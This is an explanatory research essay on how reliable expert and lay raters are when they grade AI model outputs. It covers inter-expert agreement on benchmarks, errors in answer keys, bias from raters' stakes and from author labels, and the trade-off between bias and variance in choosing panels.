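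For GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Graders from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people, and each comparison took over an hour. The graders' written reasons suggest that they spent some of this time on matters that don't require expertise. Claude, Gemini and Grok models most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. A careful layperson could notice some of these faults, such as a missing file or a badly laid-out slide. The study did not use lay graders, so its results do not show how much professional experience improved the ratings.

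### How far experts agree

Experts who grade the same answer disagree often enough to affect what an evaluation can measure. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians decide whether a reply to a medical question meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians passed 77% of answers overall, so two graders who passed answers at random at that rate would still agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement of 77.5% is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

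Few of the physicians were simply harsh or lenient. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% to the particular case and chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Developers can therefore prevent some disagreements by writing better questions, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

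GDPval's graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. They agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models improve, the same experts may agree less often even if they grade just as well.

Agreement was lower still on a task with no settled standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score research proposals written by a model. The researchers' initial preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, colleagues from a different pair agreed 68% of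 the time. These colleagues had not taken part in the conversation, so the higher figure cannot simply reflect one researcher giving way to another.

That safeguard is useful because status affects who changes their score. In *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues gave 277 medical-school reviewers fake scores attributed to other reviewers. Those with stronger publication records changed their own scores less often, and reviewers ignored whether the other scores supposedly came from their own discipline.

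Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. Because the pairs were chosen for being relatively clear, this figure doesn't measure how reliable safety researchers are in general. Transcripts of the discussions show why the remaining disagreement is hard to remove. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements and ignorance of earlier work 9%, but 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

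### What agreement implies for the highest possible score

Suppose that on a given question a share s of qualified experts would choose the more popular of two answers. Two experts picked at random agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². A judge who always gives the more popular answer matches a random expert with probability s, and no judge can do better. If s is the same for every question, an agreement rate A between experts implies

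s = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

For GDPval, where A is about 0.71, this gives 82%. The limit is lower if experts are unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest. Nobody can predict the even splits, so the limit falls to A. The true limit lies between these two values. The table applies the calculation to all three evaluations, ignoring ties in GDPval and assuming that TASTE's labels are as reliable as the judgments it checks them against.

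| Evaluation | Graders | Agreement between experts | Highest possible match with one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians | 78% | 78–87% |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 71% | 71–82% |
| TASTE | 10 AI safety researchers | 77% | 77–87% |

Even a panel that was right about everything would score at most 77% to 87% when marked against one expert at a time. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% on TASTE, so its shortfall is 17 to 27 points rather than the 40 that separate it from 100%. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

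A rater who matches experts can still be wrong, because experts can share errors. If each GDPval grader were correct 82% of the time and their errors were independent, graders would agree about 71% of the time, and a majority of three would be correct about 92% of the time. But if the whole profession were wrong about one question in ten, graders would all agree on those questions, and each would have to be right only about 72% of the time to produce the same overall agreement. No majority, however large, could then be right more than 90% of the time. Because the agreement rate is the same in both cases, a developer can't use it to determine which one applies.

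### When the experts' own answer is wrong

The best recent evidence of such mistakes comes from physics, where others can check the answers to calculations. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. They at first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

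Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere audited six well-known benchmarks, and someone from the relevant subfield reviewed each question. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises, they examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers, or automatic graders that did not recognise a correct formula in a different form. For example, one grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

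Some of the score improvements should be interpreted with caution. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the auditors had checked only the questions the model failed and dropped the flawed ones. Removing failed questions automatically raises a score. The result for CMT-Benchmark, which specialists in condensed matter physics wrote, is more informative because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions. They repaired 29 of them, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

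As a model improves, an expert's disagreement with it becomes weaker evidence that it is wrong. Suppose an answer key is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the model. A model that is right half the time will be correct in only about 5% of the cases where it contradicts the key, but one that is right 98% of the time will be correct in about 70% of them. A key that was good enough to grade last year's model may therefore have too many errors to grade its successor. These audits are still evidence that expertise helps, because it took physicists to recognise the mistakes. They did so when they had a specific objection to examine and time to redo the calculation.

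### Credentials and tested performance

Asking raters whether they have expertise can fail to identify the better ones. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well groups of people could tell whether "they" in a text refers to one person or several. Among native English speakers recruited online, those who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had declared none. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The wording of the recruitment site's question may have been the problem, since people who ticked "English language" may not have had linguistics in mind. The students may also have paid more attention than the online workers, so knowledge may not explain the whole 12-point gap. In either case, a short test on the task would have been more informative than the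 declaration.

Verified credentials are better than a ticked box, but they can still be too general. Franzoni and colleagues studied 16,636 evaluations of proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. They measured each reviewer's expertise on a proposal by how closely its text resembled the reviewer's publications. An endocrinologist counted as an expert on a trial in people with pre-diabetes but not on a study of brain disorders. They compared reviewers' scores with the publications and citations that funded projects produced, correcting statistically for the lack of results from rejected projects.

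Each step down the close experts' five-step ranking was associated with about 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations, while other reviewers' scores had no reliable relationship with either. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over which projects received money, but their scores were no more predictive than anyone else's. Citations are an imperfect measure of good research, and the foundation did not assign reviewers at random. Still, the finding suggests that developers should match raters to individual questions rather than approve them once as "doctors" or "scientists".

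Close experts were more accurate than other reviewers when they gave low scores, but made larger errors when they gave the highest ones, because they overrated proposals in their own area. Self-interest may have played a part, or they may have overestimated the importance of their subject. Averaging scores from more experts of the same kind would not remove this error. A developer could reasonably give more weight to a specialist's low scores than to her high ones.

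In a partial counterexample, Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench physicians disagreed less when they graded questions in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, and they acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect. The test also measured agreement, not accuracy.

A rater who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 69% and 91% on a 50-question test, so a short test can screen out very poor raters but cannot distinguish good ones from very good ones. The test also needs a reliable answer key, which the physics audits show is hard to write. GDPval required applicants to have at least four years in the occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues then promoted people to review others' tasks based on the quality of the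 work they had produced. They did not test how much each step improved the grading.

### Where expertise adds little

When one answer is plainly better, a beginner may be able to pick it. Three evaluators of medication advice disagreed about which chatbot answers contained errors, yet each preferred the physician's reply in at least 68 of 70 cases. Experts are more useful for rating borderline answers, which are also the ones they disagree about most.

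Expert ratings can even mislead a developer who wants to know what ordinary people like. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 graduates of leading creative writing programmes and 516 general readers with a college education compare short literary passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.41 for writing quality against 0.08 (kappa, like alpha, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement). They evidently shared a standard, but that doesn't mean the general readers were wrong about what they enjoyed. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups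 preferred the AI's passages, the general readers by a wider margin. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise found that a group made up largely of lay readers valued readability and rich language, which suggests different tastes more than poor judgment.

Judging tone can require expertise, though. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on 21 components of empathy. Agreement between the two groups was modest, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and the crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 components. The experts were applying particular theories of empathic communication, which the crowdworkers had not studied. A developer needs raters who know such a theory to judge whether a reply follows it, but can ask the person who received the reply whether it comforted them or was too long or too formal.

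## How do a rater's interests and convictions change a rating?

Specialists can differ from laypeople in what they want as well as what they know. A novelist who grades a model's prose may recognise clichés that other readers miss, but she may also fear for her income, and either could lower the score she gives. Experiments that randomly assign labels or employers show that stakes can change ratings. The average effect is often modest, but it is larger for some people and items.

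| Stake | Bias it predicts | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Money from a developer or its rival | Towards the payer's model | Comparisons between companies, safety evaluations |
| A threatened occupation | Against work the rater recognises as AI's, and towards answers that keep people in charge | Work in her own field, questions about automation |
| Political or moral conviction | Towards answers that share her values | Contested policy, harm and offence |
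| Group identity | Stricter on insults to her own group, more lenient on its ways of speaking | Toxicity, dialect, stereotypes |
| Commitment to her own theories | Towards answers that use or confirm them | Research proposals, disputed treatments |

A rater paid by a model's developer has a financial reason to be generous to that model when she grades it against a competitor's or decides whether it failed a safety test, but no such reason to prefer one of its answers over another. A red-teamer who earns a bonus for each failure has the opposite incentive, to count doubtful cases as failures.

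A researcher's commitment to a theory is harder to separate from expertise, because the researcher usually has reasons for believing the theory. The safety researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed because they had different expectations of AI systems, and it was impossible to tell from their scores whose expectations were well founded.

A rater's personal stake is usually relevant to only a few items, so an overall average can hide its effect. Suppose a radiologist makes 1,000 comparisons, 50 of them about software that could replace her. If fear for her job changes ten of those 50 choices, it affects only 1% of her choices overall but 20% of those about the software.

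### Political and moral convictions

Political slant is a useful test case because raters' political loyalties are easy to record. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, the raters perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven.

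In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round covering models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant in each model than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five. Party therefore affected how much slant people saw more than whether they saw any. The judgments both parties share are more credible because a Democrat who calls an answer left-leaning isn't favoring her own side.

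The gap between the parties is harder to interpret. Republicans may exaggerate the slant, Democrats may overlook it, or both may be measuring it from their own positions. Hall argues that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer to measure from. One reply, from an Alibaba model, said the United States should abolish the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A supporter of the death penalty would probably be more hostile to that reply than an opponent, but she would probably also notice the omissions sooner, because the missing arguments are her own.

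Convictions also affected ratings of quality. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers more highly than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers. But all three groups gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. This is encouraging for developers, although some raters may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

The same conviction can make a rater too strict on some items and too lenient on others. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues asked demographically and politically diverse participants to rate the toxicity of online posts. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to see less toxicity than other raters did in anti-Black language, but more in posts written in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. A developer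 could not correct for such a rater's leniency toward anti-Black language by adding a fixed amount to all her toxicity scores, because that would make her ratings of the dialect even harsher.

This finding may not apply to all judgments of harm, since personal traits alone explained very little of the variation in the later PluriHarms ratings. The two results are compatible because a specific belief can strongly affect ratings of the posts it concerns, even though a broad label such as "conservative" predicts little across a mixed set of requests.

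### When raters are told who wrote a text

Researchers can test whether people mark down AI work because an AI made it by showing everyone the same text and varying only the named author. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this with 556 people in *The human-authorship halo*. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story about a bus passenger in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Participants saw one passage by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the better match for a named style.

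Without labels, people chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels the figure fell to 47.8%, and with swapped labels it rose to 61.5%, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. Some of this difference may reflect respect for Queneau, whose name appeared on the human label. Haverals and Martin still found the effect with labels that omitted his name, but they tested those labels only on AI judges.

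The AI judges were more biased than the people. Across 13 models, swapping the labels changed the AI passage's share by 34.3 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned the bias in training, partly from human preference data. They did not test that explanation, but if it is right, models used as judges could repeat raters' prejudices in a stronger form.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) found a preference score of over 30% for text labelled "Human Generated" in tests of rephrasing, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human from AI text without labels, and they favoured text labelled as human even when the label was false.

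Labels have a smaller effect on ratings of advice. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice labelled as human or AI. The human label raised quality scores by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random rating under the human label would be higher than one under the AI label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The text had a larger effect than the label, with raters scoring the AI's advice 0.53 standard deviations above the human advice, whatever the label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found label effects of similar size on reliability and empathy, but none on how easy the advice was to understand. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI's alone.

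Raters are not always biased against AI labels. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the diagnostic advice was correct, physicians rated it more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human radiologist. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined earlier experiments and found that the bias varied too much to be a fixed feature of how people respond to AI. The analysis covered 191 measured effects, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026). AI labels affected judgments of meaning and creativity more than judgments of beauty and of basic qualities such as colour. Older participants and people tested online were more biased.

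Attitudes to AI help to explain why the results vary. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) analysed ratings from 254 people who had each read one of two very short stories by Claude, labelled with a human writer's name, Claude's name or no author. The average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none, and chance could account for those differences. But the averages don't show that people who liked AI were more willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name. One standard deviation of extra enthusiasm for AI went with an increase of 1.17 points under the AI label and 0.39 under the human one. Sceptics rated the story higher when they thought a person had written it, while enthusiasts did not.

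The label also changed how long readers thought the story took to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human and six for Claude, and people who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more. A threat to human pride may also lower ratings of work labeled as AI-made. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which people liked the same artwork less if they thought AI had made it. The paper attributes this to AI art challenging the belief that creativity is uniquely human. If so, the bias comes from raters identifying with humanity as a group, and developers couldn't avoid it by recruiting a more diverse panel of humans.

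Raters' moral objections may not change their other judgments if they can express the two separately. In research described by Scientific American, learning how AI art is made changed people's ethical judgments of the images but not how appealing they found them. A rater who can give only one overall score has to combine both reactions.

### Professional writers and ordinary readers

Hiding the author's name keeps a comparison fair only if raters cannot recognise AI work by its style. Professional writers are good at recognising style and have strong reasons to care who wrote a text. Opposition to AI is common among other creative workers too. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a survey in which 99% of visual artists disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all.

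In the comparison of human and AI prose by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the 28 trained readers had a further stake because they had also written the human passages, although none judged their own. Before the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, these readers preferred the AI's passage for writing quality about 27% of the time, while general readers preferred it about 57% of the time. After that training, the figures rose to 58% and 70%. The 27% comes from an odds ratio of 0.13, which is the odds of an AI win divided by the odds of a human win, and therefore the square of the ordinary odds.

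The trained readers may have changed their minds because the AI's extra training removed the bad writing they had objected to. Or they may have recognised the first passages as AI writing and marked them down for that, then failed to recognise the later ones. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the first set as AI writing but only 3% of the second. In the first set, the more strongly the detector identified a passage as AI writing, the less likely the trained readers were to choose it. Measured features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only 16% of that link. The rest could reflect dislike of AI or faults in the writing that the researchers did not measure.

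The result does show that the trained readers were willing to choose AI prose, even over work by fellow graduates. Any bias they had against it disappeared when the cues that identified it as AI-written were removed. To separate taste from prejudice, researchers could give both groups the same passages with randomly assigned author labels and compare how much the labels changed each group's ratings.

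Some writers changed their standard after learning that they had preferred a machine's writing. In debriefing interviews described in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many of them tried to base the value of writing on its process and intention instead of its aesthetic quality. That is a respectable view of literature, and some may have always held it. But a rater who adopts it only after preferring a machine's paragraph has switched to a criterion that machine writing cannot meet. A developer can limit this by fixing the criterion before anyone learns who or what wrote each passage.

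### Why a gap between groups does not prove bias

When people with a stake rate an answer differently from people without one, the gap has two parts:

gap between groups = effect of the stake on those who have it + gap that would remain without the stake.

Suppose radiologists rate an answer about X-ray software 4 out of 10, while patients rate it 7. The radiologists' fear for their jobs could explain the whole gap, but so could their knowledge, if they know that the answer misreports a study. Or they might see a merit that patients miss, which raises their score by one point, while fear lowers it by four. Even equal scores would not prove that the radiologists were unbiased, because a bias and a difference in knowledge can cancel out.

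The pattern of ratings sometimes suggests whether professionals are judging from knowledge or self-interest. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a comparison of answers about sleep in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful and more empathetic than those of sleep specialists. Professionals also rated ChatGPT higher on empathy, but they found the specialists' answers more helpful. Professionals who only wanted to protect their trade would have had reason to mark ChatGPT down on both, so the split suggests that they were using their knowledge. It is not conclusive, because a biased professional might concede empathy while defending the advice itself. In other studies that the paper reviews, medical professionals preferred AI's advice to doctors' advice, so people do not reliably rate AI harshly when it threatens their occupation.

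Asking raters who they think wrote an answer does not correct for a bias toward human experts. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 mental-health clinicians rate advice from a newspaper's experts and from GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. Yet they preferred the advice they believed was an expert's in about 94% of cases. For emotional empathy, they gave advice they attributed to experts 4.12 out of 5, and advice they attributed to AI 2.42.

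This apparent bias against AI is very large, but it may arise because clinicians who think highly of experts read a warm, sensible reply and conclude that an expert wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds a similar link between liking a poem and believing that a human wrote it, among 230 readers who rated each poem before guessing and had no information about its author. The clinicians' gap is about 1.9 standard deviations, while randomly assigned labels changed ratings of emotional empathy by only 0.21 in the advice experiment with 500 people. The raters and texts differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the clinicians' gap came from guessing the author by the quality of the advice.

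### An experiment on who hired the expert

Courts face the same problem when prosecution and defence experts disagree about a defendant. Field studies had found that forensic psychologists tended to give scores that helped the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that those studies could not identify the cause, because experts might have tilted their scores after being hired or lawyers might have chosen experts who already leaned their way.

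Experts with different convictions also tend to accept different work. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists how strongly they supported the death penalty and which side they would work for in a capital case. The 140 who would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court averaged 3.33 on a nine-point scale of support. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.04, and the 42 who would take no such case averaged 2.69. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Recruiting raters probably has a similar effect, since professionals who most dislike AI have the least reason to apply. A panel of artists who agreed to train a model could be much friendlier to AI than artists in general.

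To separate the two causes, Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to a side. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders' risk from case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts had two days of training and returned a few weeks later to score the files for $400. Each first met a supposed lawyer for their side, who made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more paid work. Everyone then received the same four files.

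Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random prosecution expert would score higher than a random defence expert about 73% of the time. On a 40-point psychopathy checklist, the average gap was about three points, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013). Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. For one offender, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34, so nobody could reliably infer an expert's side from one score.

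Random assignment settles the question that a comparison of radiologists and patients leaves open. Because the experts were assigned at random, any initial difference between the two sides in knowledge, experience or attitudes to crime should have been small and unrelated to who was paying. The second part of the gap is then zero on average, which leaves only the effect of being told whose side one is on. The design could not show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also did not isolate the effect of money, because both sides received the same fee and the gap could have come from hopes of future work, loyalty to a team or the lawyer's remarks.

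The experts spent only about 15 minutes with the lawyer, while a rater may work for the same developer for months. But most raters never meet anyone who tells them which result the client wants. The courtroom result shows that a brief assignment can bias trained people, but a developer can't infer from it how large the effect would be among its own raters. Researchers could measure that with the same design by randomly telling each rater that either a company or its competitor had hired them, then giving all the raters the same answers to grade.

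### Does training protect against bias?

Professional training did not prevent the effect in Murrie's experiment. All the participants were qualified, and recognised experts had just taught them to use both scoring tools. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* adds that greater experience did not protect evaluators, although experienced evaluators assumed that it would. The researchers found no personal characteristics that distinguished the experts who were swayed, and the result was not due to a few extreme partisans.

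Everyone in the sample was highly educated, so the experiment cannot show whether more intelligent people resist such pressure better. Educated people can reason badly even when they have no stake in the answer. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Bias in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Neal and Grisso, 2014) describes a question put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. They were asked how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If the test detects every real case, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so the chance is about 2%. Only 18% of the participants gave an answer close to this, and 45% answered 95%.

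Special methods for weighing evidence have not done much better. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 people with training in judging whether a witness is credible, many of them still students. They told each participant that they had been hired by the defence, the victim's side or the court, chosen at random, and gave everyone the same summary of a child abuse case. Half used a method designed for intelligence analysts, which involves listing the possible explanations, checking every piece of evidence against each one, and favouring the explanation with the least evidence against it.

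The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but the evidence they relied on did. Participants hired by the defence gave more weight to facts that undermined the witness than participants hired by the victim's side did. The special method did not reliably reduce this difference. The control group also had to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the experiment compared a stricter procedure with a looser one. It was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The skewed weighing of evidence is still a warning for developers, because two raters can give the same score even if one of them looked mainly for faults.

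Otzipka and Volbert also describe mixed results in earlier experiments. In one series, letters from the defence or the prosecution biased participants' judgments, and telling people to consider evidence on both sides did not reduce the bias. Another team used similar letters and found no bias. The effect is therefore real but inconsistent, and it seems to depend on how open the task is to interpretation. A study of experts on child witnesses found it mainly when the evidence was ambiguous.

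In Murrie's study, experts using the psychopathy checklist judged, for example, whether an offender was "superficially charming", and their scores differed clearly by side in three of the four cases. Their scores on the Static-99R, a more standardised tool, differed significantly by side in only one. By analogy, a developer should expect more bias when it asks an interested rater whether an answer is "responsible" than when it asks whether the answer gives the correct dose.

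## Should experts who have a stake be allowed to judge?

Removing an expert who has a stake may reduce bias but often adds random error. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how many people judge each item.

### When a biased expert beats an unbiased layperson

Suppose several raters score an answer about X-ray software out of 100, and there is a correct score. Each rater misses it by b + ε. Here b is a bias that the whole group shares, and ε is the individual's random error, which averages zero and has variance s² (so the standard deviation, s, is its typical size). The average of n raters then misses by b plus the mean of their random errors. The square of that miss is

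b² + 2b × (mean of ε) + (mean of ε)².

Over many repetitions, the middle term averages zero. The last term averages s²/n, because averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. This leaves

expected squared error = b² + s²/n.

Adding raters reduces the error from random variation in their ratings, but not the error from a bias they share. In an invented example, radiologists who fear for their jobs have a shared bias of 6 points and a standard deviation of 10, while laypeople have no bias but a standard deviation of 25.

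| Raters in each group | Expected squared error, experts | Expected squared error, laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 625 |
| 5 | 56 | 125 |
| 14 | 43.1 | 44.6 |
| 15 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| 100 | 37 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 36.1 | 0.6 |

One radiologist is far more accurate than one layperson, and radiologists remain more accurate as a group with up to 14 raters in each group. With 15 or more in each, the laypeople are more accurate, since the crossover is at (25² − 10²) / 6², or about 14.6.

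Comparing equal numbers of experts and laypeople favors the experts, who usually cost more. If one radiologist costs as much as five laypeople, the expected squared error for the same money is 136 with the radiologist and 125 with the laypeople, so the laypeople are the better choice even on the smallest budget.

The example also favors laypeople by assuming that they have no errors in common. People without medical training tend to trust fluent answers, so many of them may score the same wrong answer too high. If laypeople share a bias of 4 points, each group needs 27 raters before the laypeople become more accurate than the radiologists. If their bias is as large as the radiologists' 6 points, they never become more accurate, because they have more random error.

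Experts' biases can also cancel out. If five of ten specialists fear the software and the other five own shares in it, with equal and opposite biases of 6 points, the expected squared error falls from 46 to 10. A split of seven to three leaves an average bias of 2.4 points and an expected squared error of about 16. The cancellation depends on the biases being similar in size, and a developer rarely knows whether they are.

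A developer can also combine the two groups. The expected squared error is 41 for twenty radiologists, 31 for twenty laypeople, and about 27 for a panel of ten of each with every score counting equally. The mixed panel has half the bias of the radiologists alone and less random error than the laypeople alone.

### Small panels and large datasets

Evaluations often depend on a handful of graders, so a developer in the example with five places to fill should choose the radiologists despite their stake. A preference dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so shared bias matters more there than random error. It therefore makes sense to be stricter about stakes and less strict about expertise when choosing raters for such a dataset.

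However, n in the formula is the number of independent raters whose judgments bear on the same pattern, not the size of the dataset. Thousands of raters may help to teach a model how polite to be, while only a dozen compare answers about a rare childhood cancer. For the cancer questions, the developer has a small panel no matter how many raters there are in total, and should prefer oncologists. One person who makes 1,000 comparisons also adds much less than 1,000 people would, because her leanings affect all of them.

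The effect of a bias also depends on whether it applies equally to every answer. If a radiologist takes six points off every answer about software, she does no harm in a preference comparison between two such answers, because both lose the same amount. She distorts the comparison only if she penalises one answer more than the other, for example the one that would let software read scans alone. But even an equal deduction could do a lot of harm in an evaluation based on whether an answer scores above 70.

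### What grant reviewers know and whom they favour

The formula depends on accurate values for b and s, which developers seldom know. Grant review offers better evidence. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has proposals judged by other working scientists, who may want money to go to their own specialties. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) estimated both how much reviewers know about work in their own area and how much they favour it.

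Her data covered 93,558 applications. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains how the NIH reviewed them. Each committee had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and added 10 to 20 temporary reviewers as needed. Up to three people read an application first, and the committee rejected roughly the weakest third to half without discussion. Every member voted anonymously on the rest, and the NIH funded proposals almost strictly in order of their average score until the money ran out.

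Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She could measure the quality of even rejected applications, because the NIH expected so much preliminary evidence that applicants had often nearly finished the research, and they tended to publish it with or without the grant. Li looked for papers that the applicant published within a year of the committee's meeting and that shared at least four meaningful words with the proposal's title, then counted how often other scientists had cited them by 2008. For example, a proposal on how the parasite *Toxoplasma* enters and leaves cells matched a paper on how it leaves them, but not the same scientist's paper on a different parasite. The short window was meant to exclude work funded by the grant, and Li found no sign that winning a grant raised an application's measured quality.

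Simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would still be misleading, because good scientists get cited more. Li solved this problem by comparing applicants related to permanent reviewers with applicants related to temporary reviewers, who had similar qualifications but less influence. If two applicants before the same committee have each been cited by one reviewer, one permanent and the other temporary, the applicants should be about equally good, but the first has the more powerful ally. The data supported the assumption of equal quality fairly well. Applications with one related permanent reviewer averaged 11.4 citations and those with one related temporary reviewer averaged 10.3, a difference that chance could explain.

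To separate knowledge from favouritism, Li used the fact that they affect funding differently. In simplified form, her equation is

chance of funding = a + c × quality + f × related + k × related × quality.

Favouritism (f) raises a related applicant's chances by the same amount however good the proposal is. Knowledge (k) makes the decision depend more closely on quality, which helps strong proposals and hurts weak ones. On a graph of funding against quality, favouritism moves the line for related applicants up and knowledge makes it steeper.

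Li found both bias and expertise among related reviewers. Each related permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of scoring above the funding line by about 0.7 percentage points, regardless of quality. The average chance was 21.4%. Committees were also more than twice as responsive to quality when the related reviewer was permanent. An extra 51 citations, or one standard deviation, raised the chance by 1.6 points when the related reviewer was permanent and by 0.7 points when the reviewer was temporary. For an applicant with a temporary related reviewer, a permanent reviewer's favour would therefore have raised the chance by about as much as one standard deviation of quality.

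When Li divided the applications into quarters by quality, related permanent reviewers helped the strongest quarter but made no detectable difference to the weakest. Favouritism alone would have helped weak applications too. These reviewers probably favoured weak proposals from their own area but also recognised their faults, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

Li then simulated committees treating applicants related to permanent members as if they were unrelated, while awarding the same number of grants. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result, and the funded projects would have produced 3.1% fewer citations and 2.7% fewer publications. She concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so a funder that insists on impartial reviewers may fund worse research.

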